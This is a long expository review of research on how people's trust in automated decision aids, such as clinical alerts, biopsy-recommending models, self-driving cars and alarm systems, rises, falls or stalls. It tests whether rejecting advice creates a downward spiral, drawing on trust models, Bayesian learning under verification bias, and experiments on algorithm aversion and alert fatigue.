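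Li suggests that small early differences may have grown until people's trust split in two directions, as it does around a tipping point. But the statistical model that best fitted the ratings allowed each person to react differently to unreliability, and it would fit just as well if these people had always differed in some way the questionnaires missed. Li did not fit a model in which trust and use affect each other, so the experiment shows that trust diverged, but not that a feedback loop caused it. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee built a dynamic model that includes conversations between teammates, and found that simulated trust levels also stayed apart.

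### Why trust falls in the example

The doctor's trust falls because of one assumption: whenever she rejects an alert, her belief is pulled back towards a poor first impression. Suppose instead that rejected alerts leave her trust as it is and only accepted ones change it. The equation becomes

next T = T + 0.5 × a × (0.9 − T)

A doctor's trust can't fall while it is below 0.9. In the table, the trust of the doctor who started at 0.55 fell to 0.31, but now it rises to 0.61 in the first round and keeps rising. A doctor who starts at 0.30 accepts only 1% of the alerts, so she learns very slowly. Her trust is only 0.34 after ten rounds and doesn't pass 0.6 until the 26th. If she accepted no alerts, her trust would stay at 0.30.

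Both versions of the model have the same steep response to trust and the same missing evidence, so the drift is what turns a low-trust equilibrium into a spiral.

The juice plant experiment cannot show whether belief drifts in this way. Every trial began in automatic control, so operators could always see how the controller was working, and Gao and Lee treated its performance as permanently visible. In the model, therefore, only the operators' belief in their own manual control could drift, and the speed of that drift hardly affected the fit. Compared with very low or very high values of b₀, the middle value of 50 improved the fit by 5% in one condition and made no difference in the other three. The data therefore barely distinguish a belief that returns to its starting point immediately from one that never moves.

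People might return to their first impression if they forget what they have learned. A nurse who came to trust an alert, then spent a year on a ward without it, might come back with only her original suspicion. It is less plausible that a doctor who accepted nine alerts this morning, and saw that they were good, would revert to her first impression because she dismissed the tenth, but the spiral from 0.90 to 0.49 depends on this. Elwin and colleagues' research on memory suggests a more plausible explanation for falling trust, in which people fill in outcomes they never saw with the ones they expected.

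People's beliefs about AI often seem not to change even when they receive evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with an AI's help. (This is a different Biswas from the one who modelled overreliance.) On each of 30 trials, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. It was more likely to change the further the result was from what the person had expected.

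Some participants never changed their ratings, even though these were about 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy at both the beginning and the end of a task. The average error of the other participants shrank from about 31 points to 21. The beliefs of those whose ratings stayed the same may still have changed, because someone might round her answer or not bother to report a small change. Participants always learned whether the AI was right, so the experiment did not test what happens to beliefs without that feedback.

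Later models of trust also handle this differently. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe one by Akash and colleagues in which a fixed expectation pulls on trust at every step, much as the first impression does in Gao and Lee's model. Another, by Guo and Yang, calculates trust from a running tally of the system's successes and failures. It assumes that people see every result. If they didn't, an unseen result would presumably add nothing to the tally, leaving trust unchanged. Guo and Yang's model predicted people's trust better than two earlier models did, neither of which was Gao and Lee's.

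A tally also makes trust harder to change as experience accumulates, because one failure matters much less after three hundred successes than after three. In Gao and Lee's equations, by contrast, the three-hundredth observation influences belief as much as the third, so an experienced operator's trust is as easy to change as a new operator's.

### Other limits of the model

Gao and Lee's model has six adjustable numbers, five of them free, because the threshold depends on the size of the random fluctuations. A model this flexible can fit many patterns, and Gao and Lee call for tests on a wider range of tasks. They also had to supply the model with the capability of the controller and the operator at each moment. In the juice plant they could work this out from the known faults, but a hospital would rarely know the capability of its alerts so precisely, let alone that of each doctor.

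The model's most serious simplification is that it describes capability with a single number. The sepsis alerts that staff in Chicago found unhelpful after surgery, for example, might be valuable elsewhere in the hospital. A doctor who had learned this might accept nearly every alert on a general ward and reject nearly every one after surgery. If she split her time equally between the two, her overall acceptance rate would be about 50%, which the model could reproduce only by assuming that she had middling trust in every alert.

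## What a careful supervisor can learn about a machine she overrules

In Gao and Lee's equations, an operator who cannot see the automatic controller reverts to her first impression of it. A more careful person would revise her opinion of the machine only when she had a new result, based on what that result implied. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) asked whether such a person would eventually discover that a machine's recommendations were better than her own judgment.

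Researchers found that a careful supervisor might never be sure whether the machine is good. If it is good but the condition it looks for is rare, her trust tends to fall while she follows its advice and rise while she overrides it, so a downward spiral of trust and acceptance isn't the cause of her uncertainty.

### The biopsy model

A doctor sees one patient after another and decides each time whether to take a biopsy. She forms her own opinion, looks at the machine's recommendation, and takes the biopsy if the two together make a tumour likely enough. Because the stakes are high, she does what seems best for each patient and never takes a biopsy just to test the machine.

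The machine is either better than the doctor or worse. She knows how accurate each type would be, but not which type she has. The model allows for many levels of accuracy, and the calculations below use these:

| | Favours a biopsy if there is a tumour | Favours a biopsy if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Better machine | 90% | 10% |
| Doctor alone | 80% | 20% |
| Worse machine | 70% | 30% |

The doctor's trust is her belief, b, that she has the better machine. Log-odds, ln(b/(1 − b)), are a convenient measure of this belief because each result then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A belief of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 90% is about +2.2 and 10% is about −2.2.

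Suppose the machine recommends a biopsy and the laboratory finds a tumour. The better machine would have recommended that biopsy 90% of the time and the worse one 70%, so the doctor adds ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, to her log-odds that she has the better machine. If the laboratory finds no tumour, she adds ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10. Her log-odds change by the same amounts when she takes a biopsy against the machine's advice, rising by 0.25 if the machine was right and falling by 1.10 if it was wrong. One error therefore cancels out more than four successes. She is right to give an error more weight, because the worse type makes three times as many errors as the better one but has almost as many successes.

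If she doesn't take a biopsy, she gets no laboratory result and doesn't change her belief about the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, a term from research on medical tests. Other theorists have avoided the problem. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), for example, assumes that people see the outcome whatever they decide, and leaves for future work the case in which they see it only if they act.

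### How belief determines whose judgment she follows

Suppose that 10% of patients have tumours and that the doctor takes a biopsy whenever she puts the chance of a tumour at 12% or more. If she is more than about 65% sure that she has the better machine, she does whatever it recommends, even when she disagrees. If she is less than about 33% sure, she goes by her own opinion. Between those levels, she takes a biopsy only when she and the machine both favour one. (A doctor who needs only an 8% chance of a tumour also has a middle range, from about 29% to 68%, but in that range she takes a biopsy if either of them favours it.)

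Her belief therefore affects which of the machine's recommendations she can check. When she follows the machine, she takes a biopsy only if it recommends one, so she never checks its recommendations against biopsy. When she goes by her own opinion instead, she checks some recommendations of both kinds.

Consider a doctor who always follows the better machine. If p is the base rate, the share of patients who have tumours, her log-odds change on average by this much per patient:

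p × 0.9 × 0.25 − (1 − p) × 0.1 × 1.10

When p is 0.10, this comes to about −0.076. Out of 100 patients, the machine recommends a biopsy for nine of the ten with tumours and nine of the 90 without. Half of the biopsies therefore find nothing, but the doctor needs to see more than four successes to offset each error, so her trust falls on average. At this rate, her belief would fall from 90% to 50% in about 29 patients, even though she has the better machine and follows it every time. The average change is negative whenever the base rate is below about 0.33.

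If she has lost faith in the machine and goes by her own opinion, she takes 26 biopsies per 100 patients. The machine is right about 90% of these patients, whether or not they have tumours, so each biopsy raises her log-odds by an average of 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 1.10, or about 0.12, which is about 0.03 per patient. Her trust recovers, but more slowly than it fell, taking about 73 patients to get from 10% back to 50%.

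### What she ends up believing

De Véricourt and Gurkan proved what happens to the doctor's belief after an unlimited number of patients. With the accuracy figures above, the results are:

| Base rate | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.33 | She never settles | She becomes certain that it is worse |
| About 0.33 to 0.65 | She becomes certain that it is better | She becomes certain that it is worse |
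| Above about 0.65 | She becomes certain that it is better | She becomes certain, but possibly of the wrong answer |

In the top left cell, her belief oscillates forever. Whenever she trusts the machine enough to follow it, its false alarms lower her trust, and whenever she stops, her own biopsies raise it again. She regularly overrides the machine but never dismisses it permanently. She should follow it every time, but an observer might mistake her behavior for an irrational aversion to algorithms, or conclude that she and the machine have complementary strengths.

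In the bottom right cell, 70% of patients have tumours, so even the worse machine is usually right when it recommends a biopsy. Following the machine raises the doctor's log-odds that it is the better one by about 0.02 per patient, while going by her own opinion lowers them. She ends up certain that the machine is either better or worse, depending on chance. Her behaviour does reinforce her belief here, and she risks trusting a bad machine.

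*Learning to Choose with Categories* (2024) found the same contrast in a different model, in which a person learns from her own choices but doesn't account for how they affected which evidence she saw. This mistake can produce feedback that either corrects or entrenches her opinions. Selective evidence therefore doesn't imply a spiral, and we can't predict from it alone whether trust will rise or fall.

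The two base rates that separate the rows, 0.33 and 0.65, depend only on the accuracy of the two types of machine, provided that the doctor should follow the better type when it disagrees with her and ignore the worse one. Her own accuracy does affect how quickly she learns.

### A bias towards mistrust

So far the doctor has been fair to the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan also considered two ways in which she might not be.

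The supervisor might give her own opinion more weight than it deserves when deciding about a patient. Within limits, this affects when she switches between the machine's judgment and her own but not the table, and she will still eventually recognise a good machine if she would have done so otherwise.

A bias in how she learns from results is more harmful. Suppose she counts each of the machine's errors μ times, so that an error counts 1.10 × μ against it. With these accuracy figures, her own biopsies stop restoring her trust once μ exceeds 2.06. Above that value, if tumours are rare, she becomes certain that the better machine is the worse one.

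At a base rate of 0.10, her overrides slow the loss of trust rather than cause it. If μ is 3, her log-odds fall by 0.27 per patient while she follows the machine but by only 0.03 while she goes by her own opinion, because she then sees fewer of the errors that she exaggerates.

The model does produce a spiral when more than half of the patients have tumours. With a base rate of 0.60 and μ at 2.5, the doctor's log-odds rise by about 0.03 per patient while she follows the machine and fall by about the same amount while she overrides it. Two doctors with the same bias could therefore become certain of opposite things about the same good machine. But this happens only within a fairly narrow range of bias. At that base rate, a doctor with μ below 2.06 would come to recognise the better machine, and one with μ above 3.09 would lose faith in it even if she followed it.

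### What the machine's silence reveals

Even when the doctor is fair to the machine, she makes a mistake by ignoring patients who didn't have a biopsy, because she still knows what the machine recommended for them. If 10% of patients have tumours, the better machine recommends biopsies for 18% of patients and the worse one for 34%. A machine that recommends biopsies for 18% of patients is therefore probably the better one, and she could work this out without any laboratory results.

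When tumours are this rare, each no from the machine should raise her log-odds by ln(0.82/0.66), or about 0.22. For a doctor who follows the better machine, 100 patients should on average affect her belief like this:

| The machine's answer | Patients | Change for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and there is a tumour | 9 | +0.25 | +2.3 |
| Yes, and there is no tumour | 9 | −1.10 | −9.9 |
| No, so nobody checks | 82 | +0.22 | +17.8 |

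Her log-odds fall by 7.6 if she ignores the last row, but rise by 10.2, or about 0.10 per patient, if she counts it. She was right that nine unnecessary biopsies are bad news, but the worse machine would have caused 27.

De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that a doctor who uses all of this information, including her own opinion of the patients who didn't have biopsies, always learns which machine she has, so the oscillation and the false certainty disappear.

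A general property of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, explains why her trust in a good machine can't then fall on average. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) shows that if someone updates her beliefs by this rule, the probability she gives to the truth can be expected to rise or stay the same. Any single result can still mislead her. In the paper's example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to land on five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If it is loaded, her first throw has an 80% chance of showing another number, which would make her slightly less suspicious. But a five would increase her suspicion by more, so on average her estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.10064.

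To see why this always works, suppose the doctor could observe several things, which we can number with j. If the machine is better, the probability of observation j is ρⱼ. Because she isn't sure which machine she has, she expects j with probability λⱼ, an average over both types. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her belief in the better machine by ρⱼ/λⱼ when she sees j. If the machine really is better, she will see j with probability ρⱼ, so on average she multiplies her belief by the sum of ρⱼ²/λⱼ. This sum is never less than 1, because

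Σ ρⱼ²/λⱼ − 1 = Σ (ρⱼ − λⱼ)²/λⱼ

and squares can't be negative. The equation holds only if the ρⱼ add up to 1 and the λⱼ do too, which means that the doctor must take account of everything that could happen. When she ignores the patients for whom the machine said no, she leaves out most of what could happen, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee rules out a systematic decline in her trust, but her belief can still stall. If an observation is equally likely with either machine, ρⱼ equals λⱼ and her belief doesn't change. An unlucky run of results can also lower her trust for a while, though Francetich and Kreps bound the probability of a large drop. If a doctor has the better machine and her belief starts at 50%, there is at most a 15% chance that it ever falls below 1%.

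She must also know what each type of machine would do, and small mistakes of this kind can matter. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) examines people who learn from one another's choices but see some kinds of choice more often than others. They can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds they rarely see. But even arbitrarily small errors about how often each kind is seen can stop them from ever learning the truth.

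### Do people ignore what they can't see?

The model's most interesting results depend on the doctor overlooking what she could infer when the machine reports nothing, and experiments suggest that many people would overlook it. In Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every other number on the side they had guessed, but could leave out numbers on the other side. Participants knew this rule.

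Someone who guessed "above" might see 130, 110, 130 and 150, with two numbers hidden. The visible numbers average 130, but the hidden ones must be below 100. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. Many participants just averaged the numbers they saw. Among those whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% either corrected perfectly for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers reduced the neglect by about half, so many people had probably not thought of them.

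In Esponda and Vespa's *Endogenous sample selection* (2018), participants' own choices produced the biased evidence, as the doctor's choices do. Almost none of them corrected for the bias optimally, though they had all the data they needed.

The doctor can still learn the truth if she corrects imperfectly. De Véricourt and Gurkan also analysed doctors who give unchecked cases some weight, but less than they should. In the example with a base rate of 0.10, the doctor eventually recognises the better machine if she gives these cases at least about 43% of the proper weight. If doctors resemble Enke's participants, few will be near that level. Some will learn the truth easily, while others will keep oscillating.

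These experiments used numbers and abstract choices, and no participant was a doctor supervising a machine. The doctor in the model also makes a different mistake from the people in Elwin and colleagues' research, because she ignores missing outcomes instead of filling them in.

### When overriding stops correcting trust

In this model, a fair-minded doctor's trust recovers after she rejects the machine's advice. This contradicts premise 3 of the argument for a spiral, which was that trust fails to recover or falls after people reject advice. Once she distrusts the machine, she takes biopsies on her own initiative, and each result also shows whether the machine was right about that patient. A doctor who always went by her own opinion would eventually learn which machine she had, whatever the base rate.

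The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model learns more reliably from biopsies she chooses herself than from those the machine recommends. Consistent overriding therefore doesn't reinforce biased learning in her case, although ESMT Berlin, the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, says in its summary of their research that it can. That claim would be true of people who override a machine by doing nothing.

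Her trust can recover only if she still acts when she distrusts the machine, and de Véricourt and Gurkan assume that her own opinion is enough to make her act. Suppose instead that the machine recommends a dangerous operation, which she will perform only if the chance of a tumour is at least 55%. With a base rate of 0.10 and the same accuracy figures, she operates only when she agrees with the machine's recommendation to operate and is at least 17% sure that she has the better machine. Below that level, she stops operating and gets no more results, so her belief stops changing. Above it, her belief drifts down very slightly even if the machine is better, so sooner or later it falls below 17%. This low-trust equilibrium lasts unless she starts to learn from the machine's unchecked answers or someone else shows her new evidence.

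Acting on her own opinion also teaches her nothing about the machine unless she knows what it recommended. People in Kumar and colleagues' experiment didn't know the machine's recommendation unless they asked for it. A doctor who closes a sepsis alert without reading it has the same problem. If she later diagnoses sepsis herself, she can learn that the alert was right only if she remembers which patient it was about.

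Finally, the doctor must not invent results for patients she didn't check. Suppose 40% of patients have tumours, and she follows her own opinion when she is less than 50% sure the machine is better. Whenever it recommends a biopsy and she refuses, she assumes it was wrong. If the machine is in fact better, she dismisses 12 of its recommendations per 100 patients this way, and about seven of those 12 patients have tumours. Her log-odds that the machine is better fall by 0.08 per patient while she overrides it, but would rise by 0.02 per patient if she followed it.

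This is a real downward spiral, but it depends on her remembering disagreements better than agreements. If she gave the machine credit when its recommendation matched her judgment that a patient didn't need a biopsy, her log-odds would rise by about 0.03 per patient, even if she still counted every recommendation she dismissed as a mistake.

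## What pushes trust down: errors, false alarms and repeated alerts

Missing evidence can keep trust low, but trust usually falls only when users see something go wrong. The system makes a mistake, raises a false alarm, or interrupts so often that people stop reading its alerts. Each of these can make people reject more advice. This becomes a spiral only if the rejections then cause more of these problems or make people react more strongly to them, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

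### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) presents the best-known evidence that errors drive people away from algorithms, drawn from five studies with 2,367 people. In the first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read each applicant's file, with details such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how well the applicant had later done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

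Some participants first watched the model forecast the success of 15 applicants and learned how each had done. Others made their own 15 forecasts and learned the results. A third group did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. A later study repeated the design online with 1,036 people, who ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers.

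| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model (applicants) | Chose the model (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

These percentages come from the counts in two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, which both arrive at the published results. (A reanalysis confirms the arithmetic, not that new participants would behave the same way.)

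The model deserved more trust than people gave it. People's own forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for applicants and 90–97% more for airline passengers. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Seeing their own larger errors did not discourage people from relying on their own judgment.

Even after watching the model make forecasts, people overestimated its accuracy. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so about 18% of them were close enough to win a dollar, compared with about 14% of people's own forecasts. Participants who had seen no forecasts guessed 47% for the model and 37% for themselves. Those who had watched the model guessed 28% for the model and 33% for themselves.

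Their trust in the model had therefore become more accurate, though it was still too high. They chose badly because they had lowered their opinion of the model but not their opinion of themselves, which was even more inflated. This doesn't fully explain their choices, because people who had seen both sets of forecasts still guessed that the model would be right more often than they would, by 37% to 32%, and yet 77% of them bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

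The most important result for the loop is that trust fell because people watched the model perform. People who had not seen it perform used it most. Errors can therefore lead someone to start rejecting advice, but if she then goes back to making her own forecasts, she may also stop seeing the model's errors, and her trust would stay where the last error she saw left it.

### Do people punish algorithms more than other people?

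Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Later evidence is mixed. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller asked people to forecast a river's water level over ten rounds and decide how high to stack sandbags. Participants made a forecast, saw advice and could then revise their forecast. They all received the same advice, but 42 believed it came from an algorithm and 45 from a human expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. The later advice was good.

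Leffrang and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first forecast towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). After the bad advice, people who thought they were dealing with an algorithm did not pull back more than the others. By the last round, their use of advice had recovered by about 0.3 more than the others', a large difference given the average of 0.36. But the sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how far people pulled back. Participants also saw the adviser's average past error, which may have reassured them that the first mistake was unusual.

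*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people saw identical sequences of results attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. This would make it harder for an AI system to earn trust through good work. But if people's expectations follow a human's record more closely, a poor record should also reduce trust in a human more than trust in an AI, the reverse of what Dietvorst and colleagues suggest.

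Familiarity also seems to affect how harshly people judge an algorithm's errors. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told 594 people about a college whose admissions officer or algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who later dropped out. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was on a scale from 1 to 6. When told that humans normally did this job, they rated the algorithm's failure at 5.01 and the human's at 4.23. When told that algorithms normally did it, the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31. If this holds outside invented stories, people may become more forgiving as AI advice becomes ordinary.

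*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that general aversion to AI was small on average, at 0.21 standard deviations. It describes this aversion as strongly dependent on context and changing quickly. So the drop after people saw errors in the 2015 experiments is real, but its size may differ in other settings or at other times. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline study because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

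### Why trust settles

Researchers have to ask people about their trust repeatedly to see how individual successes and failures affect it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) did this with 75 people during a memory test. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. Then, in each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. An automated aid recommended one of the two, and they could change their answer. They learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

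| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. If the changes always stayed the same size, someone who always remembers the right picture and sticks to it would gain 1.2 points of trust each time the aid was right and lose 3.7 each time it was wrong. Her trust would hold steady only if the aid was right about 76% of the time. With an aid that was right 70% of the time, she would lose about a quarter of a point per trial until she had no trust left.

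People's trust doesn't seem to behave like this. Yang and colleagues cite related work in which the average person's trust stabilised over repeated use of the same system. A running tally, like the one in Guo and Yang's model, shows how this can happen even when failures weigh more. Suppose that trust is the share of successes in a person's tally, and that she counts every failure three times. If the system is right with probability r, her trust approaches

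r / (r + 3(1 − r))

For a system that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.8/1.4, or 57%. She undervalues the system, but her trust stays well above zero. Each new outcome also changes her trust less as the record grows. One more failure lowers it by ten percentage points after eight successes and two failures, but by only about a tenth of a point after 800 successes and 200 failures.

In the experiment, trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability. Forty trials are too few to show that trust had stopped changing, and the tally is only one possible explanation for why it would stop. But a stronger reaction to failures clearly doesn't imply an endless decline, because trust keeps falling only if the evidence keeps getting worse.

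Rejecting advice could lower trust further if it hid the aid's successes more than its failures. Suppose that the same person notices every failure but only half of the successes. Her trust now approaches 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40%, instead of 57%. If lower trust made her notice still fewer successes, the level her trust approaches would keep falling. Yang and colleagues' participants did not have this problem because they had only two pictures to choose from. Once they learned whether their final answer was right, they could tell whether the aid had been right, even when they had rejected its advice.

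### Recovery in a car that keeps driving

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021), participants watched recordings from a driving simulator in which an automated car passed through ten intersections. The car usually slowed down smoothly, starting more than 60 metres before the stop line, but at some intersections it braked hard, less than 25 metres away. Participants rated their trust after every intersection. They could press the space bar to signal that they wanted to take over, but this did not change what the car did in the recording.

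In one version, which 27 people watched, average trust started at about 77 out of 100 and rose over the first five intersections. It fell sharply when the car braked late at the sixth, then rose over the next three, more slowly than at first. When the car braked late again at the tenth, trust fell again, but by less. Other versions showed similar trends. We would expect this pattern if people were gathering evidence about a car that usually drove well, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one bad experience starts a decline that feeds on itself.

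Individuals differed widely from the average. Among the 138 people in the main analysis, Liu and colleagues identified a "confident" group of 102 and a "skeptical" group of 36. The skeptical group started with less trust, lost it faster after late braking and trusted the car less during the recovery. Some people's trust stayed low throughout, regardless of how well the car drove.

The recovery also depended on the recording, because participants kept seeing how the car drove even if they distrusted it. A real driver who distrusts the car can switch the automation off, and then she won't see it stop smoothly at the next three intersections. The study therefore shows that trust can recover when people keep receiving evidence, but it doesn't show that trust would recover if they could switch the automation off.

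### Crying wolf

An alarm can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. When people ignore a warning system because it has raised so many false alarms, researchers call it the cry wolf effect, after the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

People can comply with an alarm system, which means acting when it sounds, and they can rely on it, which in this narrower sense means trusting that nothing is wrong when it is silent and getting on with something else. A nurse who has dealt with many false sepsis alerts may stop hurrying to the bedside but still assume that patients without an alert are fine. If the system misses two cases in a week, she may start checking every patient herself but still hurry when an alert sounds. One would therefore expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed cases to reduce reliance.

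Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared the effects of missed faults and false alarms in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. As expected, missed faults mainly made the students rely less on the aid's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. False alarms reduced both this reliance and compliance with the aid's alarms, and they hurt overall performance more than missed faults did. This is probably because false alarms are more noticeable. The user stops what she is doing to check and finds nothing, whereas she may never learn about a missed fault.

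Air traffic controllers reacted differently. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined records of 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, which is consistent with the cry wolf effect, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

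The controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens and judge whether a conflict was coming. To see why this matters, suppose that ten out of 100 alerts are true, and two people each respond to 20. The first picks at random and will catch two of the ten real problems on average, while the second can tell most true alerts from false ones and may catch nine. Both have an acceptance rate of 20%, but only the first behaves like the villagers. When the condition is rare, even a good system produces many false alarms, as with the biopsies, so a low response rate on its own doesn't show that people have stopped listening.

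False alarms do the most lasting harm when they lead people to switch a system off. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. In an earlier study of pilots' trust in it, one pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore made it wait until after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it would rarely interfere without need. By the time Hobbs and Li wrote, the system had received credit for saving 13 pilots. (It uses no machine learning.)

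Once a system is off, its users get no more false alarms and no reason to change their minds, so trust stays at a low equilibrium. A downward spiral is more likely when people leave the alarm on but ignore it, because the false alarms keep annoying them and they may not find out which alarms were true.

### Too many alerts, or too little trust?

Hospitals provide the most evidence about alerts that people leave on but ignore. People often attribute high override rates, such as those for drug alerts in Seoul and in American primary care, to alert fatigue. The term covers two quite different problems. One is overload, when a doctor gets too many alerts to read each one properly. The other is that the doctor has learned to expect little from them.

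Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to tell these apart in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, whose software showed drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. About a third of the reminders and a quarter of the drug alerts repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

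Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during a visit. If that rate holds for every additional reminder, one that arrives with three others is about a third as likely to be accepted as one that arrives alone (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Seeing more patients made no clear difference.

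Ancker and colleagues also found that after the software introduced a new reminder, acceptance did not start high and then decline, as would be expected if clinicians were learning to ignore it or if each rejection made the next more likely. This is some of the most relevant evidence against a downward spiral in real use, but it has limits. Average acceptance can stay flat while some clinicians accept more and others less. The records also show only what clinicians did, not what they thought of the reminders. And patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, which gives doctors other reasons to put a reminder aside.

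Overload and distrust produce the same override in a log, but they should differ in other ways.

| | If the cause is overload | If the cause is distrust |
|---|---|---|
| On a quiet day | Acceptance rises at once | Acceptance stays low |
| When a second, unrelated system adds alerts | Acceptance of the first system's alerts falls | Little changes |
| When asked about the alerts | People may say they are good | People say they are poor |
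| After the alerts become more accurate | Little changes while there are as many of them | Acceptance rises, if people notice |

In interviews about the sepsis alert in Chicago, frequent users tended to have a lower opinion of it. But staff also closed it because they were busy, which they could do even if they trusted it.

Overload can still start the loop, because a doctor who closes alerts unread for lack of time learns as little from them as one who closes them out of distrust. She may begin with a good opinion of the system, but after a year she may remember only the interruptions and have no evidence to support that opinion. She then has no reason to make time for the alerts, and making them more accurate would not give her one unless she read them.

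### Does rejecting advice itself lower trust?

Overriding an alert may itself lower trust, whatever the system does. Psychologists have long suggested that people think better of an option after choosing it, so that they can feel they chose well. Through the same self-justification, a doctor who overrules an alert might tell herself that it was probably useless. Each rejection would then make the next one easier, so low acceptance would lower acceptance further.

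The evidence for self-justification in this setting is weak, and some of it points the other way. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people sometimes started with the wrong answer, rejected the right advice and then learned that they had been wrong. A need to justify themselves would have given them reason to belittle the aid, but their trust in it rose by 1.6 points, not clearly less than the 1.9 points when people accepted the same kind of advice. When the advice was wrong, people who had started with the right answer lost 5.0 points of trust if they followed it and 3.7 if they rejected it, presumably because the mistake did them no harm when they rejected it.

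The participants learned the result within seconds, which made a wrong decision hard to explain away, but a doctor who never hears what happened to the patient can keep believing she was right. The participants also chose when to reject advice, so those who rejected it may have differed from those who didn't. A better test would randomly assign some people to override a recommendation, give everyone the same information about the system, and then compare the groups' trust.

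Dietvorst and colleagues asked people how confident they were in the model only after they had chosen between it and themselves. In the first study, confidence averaged 2.49 out of 5 among people who had watched the model and 3.04 among those who had seen nothing. People were randomly assigned to these groups, so watching the model must have caused the difference. But it may have done so partly by leading people to reject the model, which then made them report less confidence in it. Because the question came after the choice, the data can't separate this from a direct effect of watching on confidence.

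In the same experiments, people who made 15 forecasts by themselves and saw the results were no more confident in their own ability than people who had made none (2.47 against 2.70, a difference that could be due to chance). They were also about as willing to use the model. This is mild evidence against the idea that self-confidence grows with each override as a person gets used to working alone. But these people saw their own mistakes, and practice without results might well have a different effect.

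When people become more confident in themselves, they reject more advice without thinking less of the adviser. In another of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, some participants earned a bonus for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than within five. They were more confident in their own forecasts than participants with stricter targets (3.20 against 2.67), but about equally confident in the model. They chose the model less often, and a statistical analysis attributed this to their confidence in themselves. Acceptance rates alone would not distinguish them from people who had lost trust in the model.

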